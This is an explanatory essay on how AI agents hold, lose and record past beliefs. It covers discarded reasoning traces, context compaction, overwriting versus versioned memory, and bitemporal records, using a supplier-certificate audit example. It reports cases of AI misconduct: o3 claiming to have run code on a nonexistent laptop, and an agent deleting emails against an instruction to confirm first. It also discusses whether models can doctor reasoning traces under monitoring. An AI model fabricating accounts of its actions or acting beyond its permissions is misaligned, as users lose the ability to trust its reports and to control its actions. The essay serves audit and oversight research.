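# Whether AI systems can keep accurate records of their own past beliefs

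## What counts as a past belief, and where an AI system holds it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as reading documents, running other software, writing messages and paying bills. Many agents work for weeks at a time and keep notes, which they later correct, shorten or discard. Their developers also retrain or replace the underlying model. Each of these changes can alter what the agent takes to be true. Anyone who later wants to explain or check something the agent did needs to know what it believed at the time, but the agent may no longer have those beliefs. A belief here is a claim that the system treats as true, whether or not the system is conscious. Its answers and actions, its internal representations or an entry in its memory can show that it holds a belief.

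Suppose an AI purchasing agent at a manufacturing firm reads in a registry on 2 March that a supplier's safety certificate is valid. On 5 March it pays the supplier. On 10 March it receives a notice that the certifying body had revoked the certificate on 1 March. On 15 April an auditor asks what the agent believed when it paid.

The auditor may be asking what was true on 5 March, what the agent believed that day, or why the agent believed it. By 5 March, the supplier had been without a valid certificate for four days. The agent believed the certificate was valid because it relied on the registry entry of 2 March, which was a day out of date when the agent read it.

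These answers can easily differ. After 10 March, a well-run agent corrects its notes, and a note that reads "certificate revoked 1 March" is accurate. But if the note doesn't show when the agent learned of the revocation, it can't answer the question about the payment, and an auditor who finds it could conclude that the agent knowingly paid an uncertified supplier.

### The context window, external memory and the weights

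While the agent works, its model reads a stretch of text called the context window, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and the documents it has opened. On 2 March the context window included the registry entry. As the model reads, it stores intermediate results, but its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, don't change. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every attention layer computes a "key", which works as an index, and a "value", which carries the information. Later tokens use information from earlier ones by matching against their keys. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 such links to earlier positions.

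A belief in the context is much more than a line of text. But Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that with fixed weights, the sequence of tokens determines the model's state, so someone who kept the exact text and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) could in principle compute that state again. Updating a belief in the context means adding text. If the notice of 10 March arrived in the same session, it would appear below the registry entry, and both would remain until the software trimmed or summarized the history. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, classifies all this as session-level memory, which need not persist from one interaction to the next.

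Agents use external memory for information that must last longer. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines it as any store outside the model's parameters or state that the agent reads and writes through explicit operations. The purchasing agent might write "supplier certified" to a database on 2 March and retrieve the line three days later in a new session. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that bigger context windows do not make such stores redundant, because they offer no storage across sessions, no selective retrieval from months of history, and no way to delete information or control access to it. An agent updates external memory by adding, overwriting or deleting an entry, or by marking it as replaced.

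It helps to distinguish an entry from its source. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) separates the source record, which nobody alters once it exists, the one-line memory that an agent draws from it, and the record that is current now. The registry page of 2 March is still the source of the agent's note after the revocation notice arrives. The note is then out of date, but the link from the note to the page is still correct, and answering the auditor's "why" requires that link.

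The weights are the least accessible of the three places. Developers change them by further training or by editing some directly, and *Learning to Remember* describes memory inside the model as often less transparent than external stores and harder to edit safely. A model is unlikely to have learned about one supplier's certificate in training, but it may well have learned that the supplier is reputable, or that such certificates usually run for years. Some systems also deliberately move facts into the weights. In *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026), new facts go first to an external store, and the system later fine-tunes the model on the most valuable ones. If such a system had fine-tuned the model on "certificate valid" on 6 March, correcting the database on 10 March would not have changed the weights.

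One belief can therefore be stored in several places. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over explicit memory, retrieved passages, accumulated summaries and parameters, and asks how an agent should revise a belief when only some parts of it are explicit propositions. The parts can also contradict each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists conflicts between context and weights, among passages in the context, and within the weights themselves. Conflicts within the weights show up when rewording a question changes the answer.

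Whether a model follows its context or its trained knowledge depends heavily on the situation. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 factual questions, each with a sentence asserting a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models followed the sentence less often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. In a smaller follow-up that told the models to use their own knowledge, the five followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time. An auditor who knows what each store contained on 5 March still cannot tell which one determined the payment without knowing how the software framed the task.

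AI systems also have trouble with conflicts inside external memory. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hid pairs of remarks in long chat histories, with the later remark undercutting the earlier one without openly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later. The best model evaluated answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly, and systems often retrieved the newer remark but failed to act on it. *Operative Contexts* uses the term "operative contexts" for the information that guides an agent's behaviour, as distinct from information it has only stored. If the database held "supplier certified" on 5 March, the claim was available to the agent but may have played no part in the payment.

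### In what sense a model has beliefs

Whether any of this deserves the name of belief is a matter of dispute. On the interpretationist view, a system has a belief if its actions are predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and asked 16 different things about each case: a probability, a decision, a bet at given odds. They then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j* the model is

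logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The chance of a yes must rise with the degree of belief, and αⱼ and βⱼ fix where the tipping point lies and how sharp it is. If a model's answers had no common core, a *z* inferred from some of them would say little about the rest. For highly capable models it ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance gives 50%. Weak models did much worse.

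Representationalists also require the model to have the right kind of internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of the main philosophical theories of representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are more guarded and set four requirements, each a matter of degree. The internal state should be accurate, coherent across logically related claims, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. They also answer the best-known sceptical argument, Murray Shanahan's claim that a bare language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains.

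There are better reasons for doubt. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of propositions like "the Earth is round", using appeals to friendship and general scepticism but no evidence. They found conversations across the models and propositions in which the models gave way, although some of the newer ones held out longer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes telling Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was a different model called Qwen. Gemini kept to this so firmly that the paper treats it as a real change of belief, whereas an instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen had no such effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes that the tools researchers train to detect truth from a model's internal states may be picking up coherence or likelihood instead.

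Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything, but an audit needs only the thin sense of belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends roughly that sense, arguing that ordinary practice gives defeasible grounds for ascribing undemanding states such as belief, while consciousness calls for more caution. The purchasing agent is also an easier case than a chatbot, because its assertions can be checked against a payment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that pure conversation provides no such action to check against.

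The doubts do show that a model's beliefs depend on its context far more than a person's do, which affects whose belief the auditor should look for. Many conversations use the same weights at once, and only one of them included the registry entry. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to ascribe beliefs to the model as it runs in a single conversation, or to a persona within it. They also report Jonathan Birch's opposing view that nothing persists from one step to the next except the transcript and the similarity of the weights.

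Smolin and Wilder have evidence that the choice matters in practice. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each run. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Asking a fresh copy of the same model the auditor's question would therefore give some indication of what the agent believed on 5 March, but a poor one if the agent's original reasoning is missing.

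### Record, reconstruction and self-report

A record is a trace made when the system held the belief and kept unchanged since. Examples would be a saved copy of the registry page as the agent received it on 2 March, or a log of the full text in the context window at the moment of payment. A reconstruction is an account produced later from whatever is available then. If an engineer loads the checkpoint in use on 5 March, gives it the logged text and asks about the certificate, the result is a reconstruction, probably a good one. A reconstruction based only on a summary written in April would be much weaker.

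A self-report is what a model says about its own beliefs, reasons or actions. Shkolnikov shows that a later self-report can prove little about an earlier choice. Suppose a user asks a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers 7. If the game is repeated with no randomness in the model's outputs until the final answer, the model's state before the last question is identical in every run. The final answers may still differ, and those differences can't come from choices made earlier in each run. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating such an answer as proof of an earlier choice or reason.

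The certificate case is less extreme, because the agent did read something on 2 March. But if the auditor asks the agent on 15 April, it answers from a state that includes the question and quite possibly the notice of 10 March. A correct answer may be a good inference from the surviving notes, with nothing carried over from the time of payment.

A record can also include a self-report. Suppose the agent wrote "certificate valid, proceeding" just before it paid, and the line was saved in the log. That line is firm evidence that the agent produced those words on 5 March, but weaker evidence that it based its decision on the certificate.

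### Four tests of an accurate record

An accurate record of a past belief matches what the system believed. An agent that shortens its notes can turn "the registry listed the certificate as valid on 2 March" into "the supplier is safe", which is a different claim. We can only ask for limited precision, though, because several slightly different beliefs may predict the same behaviour equally well.

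It also has the right date. From 2 March to 10 March, the agent believed the certificate was valid, but it had expired on 1 March. A single date field can't hold both kinds of date, so a memory needs to record when a fact was true separately from when the system believed it.

The right confidence to record is harder to get. It is how sure the agent was, which may be quite different from how sure it should have been. Models will state their confidence when asked, but Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. In four models, it scored 0.53 to 0.65 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers scored 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the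 model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it.

This fits with Smolin and Wilder, who found that for the best models, one stated probability has over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. They measured predictive power against the model's other answers, not against the truth. A confidence level recorded on 5 March is therefore useful to an auditor who wants to know how ready the agent was to act, but much less useful as a measure of how good the agent's evidence was.

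Finally, the record has to link the belief to the action it informed, because models do not always act on the beliefs they state. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of play in a game with hidden information, found that a model's move may not match its stated belief even at the moment it moves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models described their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had models debate moral and safety questions. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its positions and 40.0% of its actions.

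The gap is smaller in the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, but that result covers only one-off decisions, and a purchasing agent acts at the end of a long chain of decisions. The agent may have believed in the certificate but paid for some other reason, such as the invoice being due. To rule that out, the auditor needs to know what was in the model's context at the payment step, and ideally whether it would still have paid with the certificate line removed. Foster describes the difficulty as keeping agents accountable over periods so long that the relevant context has left their working memory, as it almost certainly has six weeks after the payment.

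## What is lost when conversations are summarized and reasoning is discarded

An agent loses beliefs faster from its context window than from the other two places it holds them. The reasoning behind a payment can disappear from the context window as soon as someone asks about the payment, and a summary may replace the whole conversation within hours.

### What the model reads at each turn

A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". The software around the model therefore has to send the instructions, the earlier messages, any tool results and the new message every time. Some providers store the conversation and reassemble it on their own servers, but the model still depends on what they give it.

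Most current models also write a reasoning trace before they answer. Suppose that on 5 March the purchasing agent writes in its trace that the three-day-old registry entry is recent enough and that the invoice is due. It pays, and replies "Payment sent". A manager then asks, "Why did you pay today?" If the software drops old traces, the model receives only the invoice, the registry note, its own reply and the question. It can see that it paid, but it has to infer the reason from documents that anyone else could read. The manager can't tell from the wording that the answer is a reconstruction.

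Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes a model that looks up the weather with a tool. The model's reasoning trace stays in the context while it waits for the tool's result, because Anthropic counts the whole exchange as one turn. On older Claude models, the user's next message ends the turn, and Anthropic's servers then remove every earlier trace. So when a user asks one of these models "why did you say that?", it no longer has the text that would best answer the question.

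OpenAI puts the length of reasoning traces at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A trace that stays in the context takes up space, and developers pay for it again each time the model processes it, which helps explain why traces are discarded.

### The laptop that did not exist

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Its researchers collected more than 1,000 conversations and found 71 transcripts in which the model claimed to have run code outside the chat, on a laptop that did not exist.

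Transluce suggested that discarded reasoning traces contributed to such claims. Without its trace, a model has no record of how it arrived at a number. If a user asks, it may give whatever explanation fits the rest of the conversation, and a claim to have used a computer fits well.

Transluce proposed missing reasoning traces as a cause but didn't isolate their effect. A missing trace could explain why o3 had no record of where a number came from, but not why it made up a laptop instead of reporting that it had no record. It also couldn't explain a false claim in a first reply, which the model writes with its trace still in its context. Shkolnikov's later number game, in which a model names a choice it may never have made, shows similar behaviour but doesn't settle the cause either. A proper test would give one model the same follow-up questions with and without its earlier traces. Some of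 OpenAI's newer models have a setting that switches between the two, so this test should now be easy to run.

### Who keeps earlier traces, and who can read them

The usual practice has changed since o3. When GPT-5.5 was the company's newest model, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described the reasoning from earlier steps as "discarded". The current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic gives these defaults:

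| Models | Traces from earlier turns | What the developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Left out | A summary, on request |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept | A summary, on request |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Removed at the user's next message | A summary |
| Later Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Kept | A summary, on most models only on request |

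"Kept" means that the model can still read the trace, though nobody outside the provider can. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each response. The developer stores it and sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model. The readable version is a summary written by a different model, and the model that did the reasoning never sees it. The purchasing firm could therefore hold a complete copy of its agent's reasoning from 5 March but be able to read only another model's account of it. OpenAI also encrypts traces and offers only summaries.

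The companies encrypt reasoning traces mainly to stop distillation, the practice of training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a trace. On its newest models, Anthropic now checks that this earlier text is unchanged. Encryption also keeps private information in a trace from leaking when someone shares a transcript. These are good reasons, but the restrictions also apply to honest investigators.

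Limits on reusing reasoning traces matter most when an investigator questions the agent long after the event. According to *Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, each trace is tied to the text before it, to certain models and, for some models, to one account. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use a trace that Fable 5.2 wrote. If the firm has switched to Opus 5.5 by 15 April, Anthropic's servers drop the old trace without an error message, and the new model answers the auditor without it. OpenAI similarly lets traces carry over only within a model family. Both companies list dropped traces in a response field called `input_transformations`. An auditor who doesn't check that field can't tell whether the model read its old reasons or guessed them.

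Anthropic's rules require a developer who removes a password or someone's personal details from an old conversation to also remove every reasoning trace after the first place that data appears. If the registry page of 2 March contained a private phone number, the firm would lose the reasoning behind the payment when it removed the number. Asking the agent to write out its reasoning in an ordinary reply may not help, since several current Claude models can refuse such requests. OpenAI stores responses for only 30 days unless the developer attaches them to a longer-lived conversation object, so a response from 5 March could be deleted eleven days before the auditor arrives.

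If the firm keeps the same model, the same account and an unedited conversation, though, the agent can read its own trace from 5 March when it answers. This puts it in a much better position than o3. Experiments on introspection address the separate question of how well models report on their own states.

### Whether a trace shows the real basis of an answer

Some would reply that this loss matters little, because a trace may not show why a model answered as it did. A model computes its answer through its internal states, and the trace may leave out some of what influenced that answer. The purchasing agent might have paid because the invoice was due, regardless of what it wrote about the certificate in its trace.

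One version of this worry is that models doctor their traces on purpose, and there is some evidence on whether they can. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues tested 13 reasoning models on over 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to write it only in lowercase or to avoid certain keywords. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing, then kept failing. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning and more training made control worse. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

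A model that can't keep its trace in lowercase is unlikely to be good at writing a false one on demand. But these results predate the GPT-6 models, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why models control their traces so poorly or whether that will change. More importantly, the test measures control, not faithfulness. A model could leave the decisive reason out of its trace without trying to hide it. OpenAI also warns that directly rewarding certain kinds of trace during training could make traces less informative.

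Smolin and Wilder's repeated runs of the same case suggest that the traces affect the answers, but much that the traces never mention could also influence them.

An auditor should treat a trace as evidence of the agent's reasons and look for other evidence to compare it with. Even an imperfect trace has one advantage over an explanation given in April, because the agent wrote it before the payment and the revocation notice of 10 March can't have influenced it.

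### How compaction works

Keeping every trace fills the context window sooner, and a long task will fill it in any case. The software then runs a compactor, usually a language model with instructions to summarize, and the agent continues from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, state the trigger as

ℓ(*H*) ≥ α · *L*,

where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the conversation in tokens, *L* is the most the model can read, and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. Their main tests compact conversations at roughly 80% of a 128,000-token window. In the documentation for its model-testing software, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses 90% in an example.

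Compactors are meant to let the agent finish its task, so their summaries record the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. Once the purchasing agent has paid, a good summary might read "Supplier paid on 5 March. Next: file the receipt." It leaves out the certificate because the agent no longer needs it, so a summary that serves the task well can still be useless to the auditor.

An auditor may not be able to read the summary. OpenAI returns compacted conversations as an encrypted item that it does not intend people to interpret, and the example in xAI's *Advanced API Usage* also returns an encrypted block. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw, however, write their summaries in plain text.

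On a long task, the compactor soon has to summarize its own summaries. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write this as

*S*ₜ = *C*(*S*ₜ₋₁, Δₜ),

where *C* is the compactor, *S*ₜ₋₁ the previous summary and Δₜ everything that has happened since. The original conversation doesn't appear in the formula. "The registry listed the certificate as valid on 2 March" might become "certificate verified", and then "supplier approved". The first step loses the source and the date, and the second loses the certificate. No later summary can restore them, because the compactor has nothing to check against.

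### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. To see whether compaction could cause this, Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not give it permission to delete anything.

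Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. In one summary, the request for suggestions had become a task to delete promotional mail and spam. An agent working from that summary believes the user asked for the deletions, and would presumably tell an investigator so in good faith.

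Only 25 of the 100 sessions had a summary that kept the user's instruction. In another 47, the agent had lost the instruction but happened not to violate it, so nobody watching its behaviour would have noticed the loss. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they probably contain far fewer than 100 independent summaries. The experiment shows clearly that compaction can cause such deletions, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it does.

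The larger part of the study gives better evidence of how often compaction loses instructions. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into 50 long histories for each of three settings (chat, tool use and online research), and checked which ones remained after compaction. The compactors kept 17% on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. The team also tested 126 instructions from real GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

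In the tool-use setting, the better compactors kept around 90% of instructions from histories of 10,000 tokens, but far fewer from histories of 100,000. The summaries hardly grew over that range, so each had to cover ten times as much text. Most compactors also kept an instruction more often if it came late in the conversation. Instructions about *how* to reach a result were lost most often. The purchasing agent's instruction to "check the registry again on the day you pay" would be one of these, and an auditor would want to know whether the agent still had it on 5 March.

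All of these figures concern users' instructions to the agent, so they measure its beliefs about its permissions. Facts about the world may survive at a different rate. *Governance Decay* (2026), cited in Vaughan's *TRACE and the Context Compression Instability Problem*, similarly notes that compaction can silently erase safety constraints during long tasks.

### Agents that lose their place

Compaction also affects what an agent believes about its own progress. Min and colleagues studied this with AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. An agent in AppWorld can look up forgotten facts again, so losing them should do little harm.

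At each decision after a compaction, the researchers sampled 24 possible next actions and compared them with what the agent would do with the full history. They scored the difference from 0, meaning the same mix of actions, to 1, meaning no overlap. The difference was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the latest events word for word, 0.233 when the compactor had summarized those events in a new summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the new summary kept only about two-fifths of the influence that the latest events had in their original form.

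The agents also had trouble recognizing that they had finished. With room for only 2,000 tokens, an agent working from a summary stopped at the right point in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for an agent with the full history and 77.2% for one whose oldest messages were cut and the rest kept verbatim. A purchasing agent with this problem might not realize that it had already paid the supplier. When Min and colleagues let agents continue from 590 compaction points, those with the new summary immediately ran into more errors and later repeated their earlier actions more often.

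These windows are tiny by current standards, so the experiments compress much more often and more severely than a typical deployment. Min and colleagues also can't tell how much of the effect comes from missing information, a distorted account of progress, or the agent's failure to use what the summary contains.

The compactor's instructions matter a great deal. Min and colleagues built TRACE, a system that compares summaries by the errors and repetitions that follow them and rewrites the instructions accordingly. With the model MiniMax-M3, agents completed 85.7% of tasks without compaction, 71.4% with OpenClaw's standard instructions and 77.1% with TRACE's. Another model, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 46.1% with the standard instructions and 84.5% with TRACE's, slightly above the 82.7% it scored without compaction. Agents can evidently work well from summaries, but completing a task doesn't show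 that the summary kept the information an auditor would need.

Min and colleagues found that longer tasks suffered more, which is consistent with errors building up evenly with each new summary. But *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), which used similar tasks with MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, found that most compactions only made the agent do some extra work, while a small number did severe damage. One bad summary in a chain may matter more than the length of the chain. Nobody knows in advance which summary will be the bad one, so a developer would have to save the text from before every compaction.

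### Keeping some things out of the summary

Wang and colleagues reduced the loss of instructions by having a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the instructions, and the agent complied with them in 93% to 96% of test questions. Anthropic's compaction service can keep the most recent turns word for word, which should help with the problems that Min and colleagues found.

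Both remedies require deciding in advance what to keep. That works for a user's instructions, which are easy to recognize, but less well for beliefs, because nobody knew on 5 March that the certificate would matter in April. It is safer to save the full conversation elsewhere before compacting it. Compaction changes what the model reads, but the software doesn't have to delete the original. The auditor can then see what information the agent had when it paid, but the agent can't, unless it also has a memory that outlasts the session.

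## Memory stores that overwrite and memory stores that keep versions

Notes in external memory outlast the session, but an agent can still lose an old belief when it corrects the note that recorded it. On 10 March the purchasing agent has an entry that reads "certificate valid" and a notice that contradicts it. The memory software must keep the old entry for the auditor to see in April what the agent had on file when it paid.

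### How a statement gets into memory

Most memory systems for agents store new information in much the same way, described in *Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026). A language model reads each new document or message and extracts short factual statements. The software converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the closest existing entries. A model then compares the statement with those entries and decides whether to create a new entry, update an old one, reinforce an old one that the statement supports, flag a conflict, or skip the statement.

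If the model chooses an update, it also writes the entry's new text:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Merge(*s*ₜ, *o*),

where *s*ₜ is the old text and *o* the new statement. This has the same form as the formula for repeated compaction, and if the software stores only *s*ₜ₊₁, it loses information in the same way.

### What an overwriting store loses

Mem0, an open-source memory system, used to overwrite old memories. The 2025 paper *Mem0*, by Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, describes a version in which a model extracted statements from each new pair of messages, using a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages as background. For each statement, the software fetched the ten most similar memories, and GPT-4o-mini chose whether to add a memory, update one, delete one that the new information contradicted, or do nothing.

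On 10 March, a memory store that overwrites would replace "certificate valid" with "certificate revoked 1 March". If the agent searched its memory on 15 April, it would find the revocation but no record that it had once believed the certificate was valid.

In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare eleven memory systems, including their own, and list several others that overwrite. Memobase, for example, keeps only the current value in each slot of a user's profile and deletes the raw messages after processing them, so nobody can check an entry against its source. Zhu and Wu are describing their competitors, and their account of Mem0 was already out of date because Mem0 switched in April 2026 to a method that only adds memories.

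Mem0 said that overwriting had sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and that deletions had removed things that mattered later. The new version, which keeps old memories, scored 92.5 on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, up from 71.4 for the old version. Mem0 also changed its search method in the same release, so the gain can't all be attributed to keeping old memories.

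### Ways of keeping the old entry

An append-only store keeps both "certificate valid" and "certificate revoked 1 March". If each entry records when it was written, the auditor can see which entries existed on 5 March. But the agent has to work out which entry is current every time it searches. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, give the example of a runner who reports a personal best of 27:12 over five kilometres and months later mentions beating it with 25:50. A search for the personal best tends to return the older time, because the earlier message is worded more like the question. A purchasing agent that retrieved the older certificate entry in the same way might pay the supplier again.

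Other stores show the agent the current text of each entry and keep the earlier versions. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in its managed service creates a version that nobody can alter. The company's announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, adds that a log shows which agent and session each memory came from. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a similar history for its Memory Bank, and a post on Google's developer forum, *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, compares it to the commit history programmers keep for their code.

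These histories can have time limits. i-SCOOP, a technology site, reports that Anthropic keeps memory versions for 30 days, but always keeps the most recent ones, however old they are. The entry of 2 March is 44 days old when the auditor arrives. It may survive if the agent has rarely edited that memory, but a firm that expects audits should export the history.

A simpler method is to copy the whole memory on a schedule, say every midnight. A copy shows all the entries together, which helps when several are relevant to a decision. But if the agent writes an entry at nine in the morning, makes a payment based on it at ten and corrects it at five in the afternoon, no midnight copy will contain the original entry. A complete log of changes avoids this gap, because software can replay it to rebuild the memory as it stood at any moment.

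### Logging changes of belief and keeping rival claims

All these stores keep text. Nous, which Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes, instead stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as the status of a certificate. When a new observation arrives, the software applies Bayes' rule:

*p*ₙₑ𝓌(*v*) ∝ L(*obs* | *v*) · *p*ₒₗ𝒹(*v*).

The likelihood L is 1 − ε if *v* is the value observed, and the other values share the remaining ε. Singh gives ε = 0.01 as an example. Suppose the memory puts 95% on "valid" and 5% on "revoked" when the notice arrives. The new probability of "revoked" is

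(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84%.

Nous also calculates how surprising the observation was, −log₂ 0.05 or about 4.3 bits. It then logs a "delta" containing the old and new probabilities, the surprise, the time and the text of the evidence. From this delta, an auditor can learn what the memory held before and after 10 March and which document caused the change.

Between observations, Nous gradually moves its probabilities towards an even split because old information goes stale. The log therefore doesn't contain the memory's exact state on 5 March, although anyone who knows the rate of decay can calculate it. The probabilities also come from a formula, so they may not match the confidence of the agent's model at the time of the payment.

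Singh found that on part of LoCoMo, the Bayesian rule did no better than keeping the latest value. It did better in a test with contradictory and unreliable sources, scoring 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest value and 90 for a language model that read the raw memory. Both tests measured the accuracy of current answers. The log of deltas would be just as useful to an auditor if the software just kept the latest value.

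Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, are worried about a different loss. Suppose an online service times out several times and the agent stores "service failed". It then avoids the service and never sees the evidence that would correct the entry. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate explanations, here a permanent failure and a temporary limit on requests, each with its own probability. Evidence of strength Δ for a candidate raises its probability *p* to

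min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99).

In BeliefMem, a candidate at 0.6 rises to 0.8 if it receives evidence of strength 0.5, and drops to 0.25 if the evidence supports a rival instead. BeliefMem archives the old version after each merge, which preserves the history.

The rival candidates may interest the auditor more than the exact numbers. If the agent had "the registry may be out of date" stored on 5 March and paid anyway, that looks quite different from never having considered it. The numbers need careful reading because BeliefMem updates each candidate separately, so they don't have to add up to one, and two incompatible claims can both have a value of 0.8.

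Qin and Lu's system also keeps conflicts open, but without probabilities. It gives each attribute one current value, linked to the value it replaced. A model classifies each new statement as supporting the current value, replacing it, showing that it was wrong, withdrawing it, competing with it or settling an earlier conflict. The software marks an outdated value as "superseded" and one that turned out to be wrong as "contradicted". In the certificate case, the old entry should be marked "contradicted".

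The links let the software undo a mistake. If the certifying body announced on 20 March that the revocation notice was an error, the software could follow the link from "revoked" back to "valid" and restore it. Qin and Lu report that their system recovered the earlier value in 100% of such tests, while an overwriting store recovered it in 0%. This follows almost directly from the designs, since an overwriting store doesn't keep the earlier value.

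### Recording two kinds of time

A version history shows when the memory changed, but not when the facts did. Long before AI agents existed, database researchers addressed this problem by giving every entry two periods. Valid time is the period when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time is the period when the system's memory listed it as true. The 2011 edition of SQL, the standard database language, supports both, although Niksarli and Baheti (2026) note in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* that most applications make little use of them.

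The clearest version for agents is in Zhang (2026), in *TGMS*, which describes a database that language models query through a fixed set of operations. Each fact in it has a permanent identity and one or more versions, and each version has two intervals:

valid time [vtₛ, vtₑ) and transaction time [ttₛ, ttₑ).

The intervals are half-open, meaning that they include their first moment but not their last. When one version ends at the moment another begins, that moment belongs only to the new one. A version with no known end gets a date so far in the future that it works as infinity. The snapshot G(*t*, *tt*) then contains every version for which

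vtₛ ≤ *t* < vtₑ and ttₛ ≤ *tt* < ttₑ.

In words, G(*t*, *tt*) is what the memory held at time *tt* about the state of the world at time *t*.

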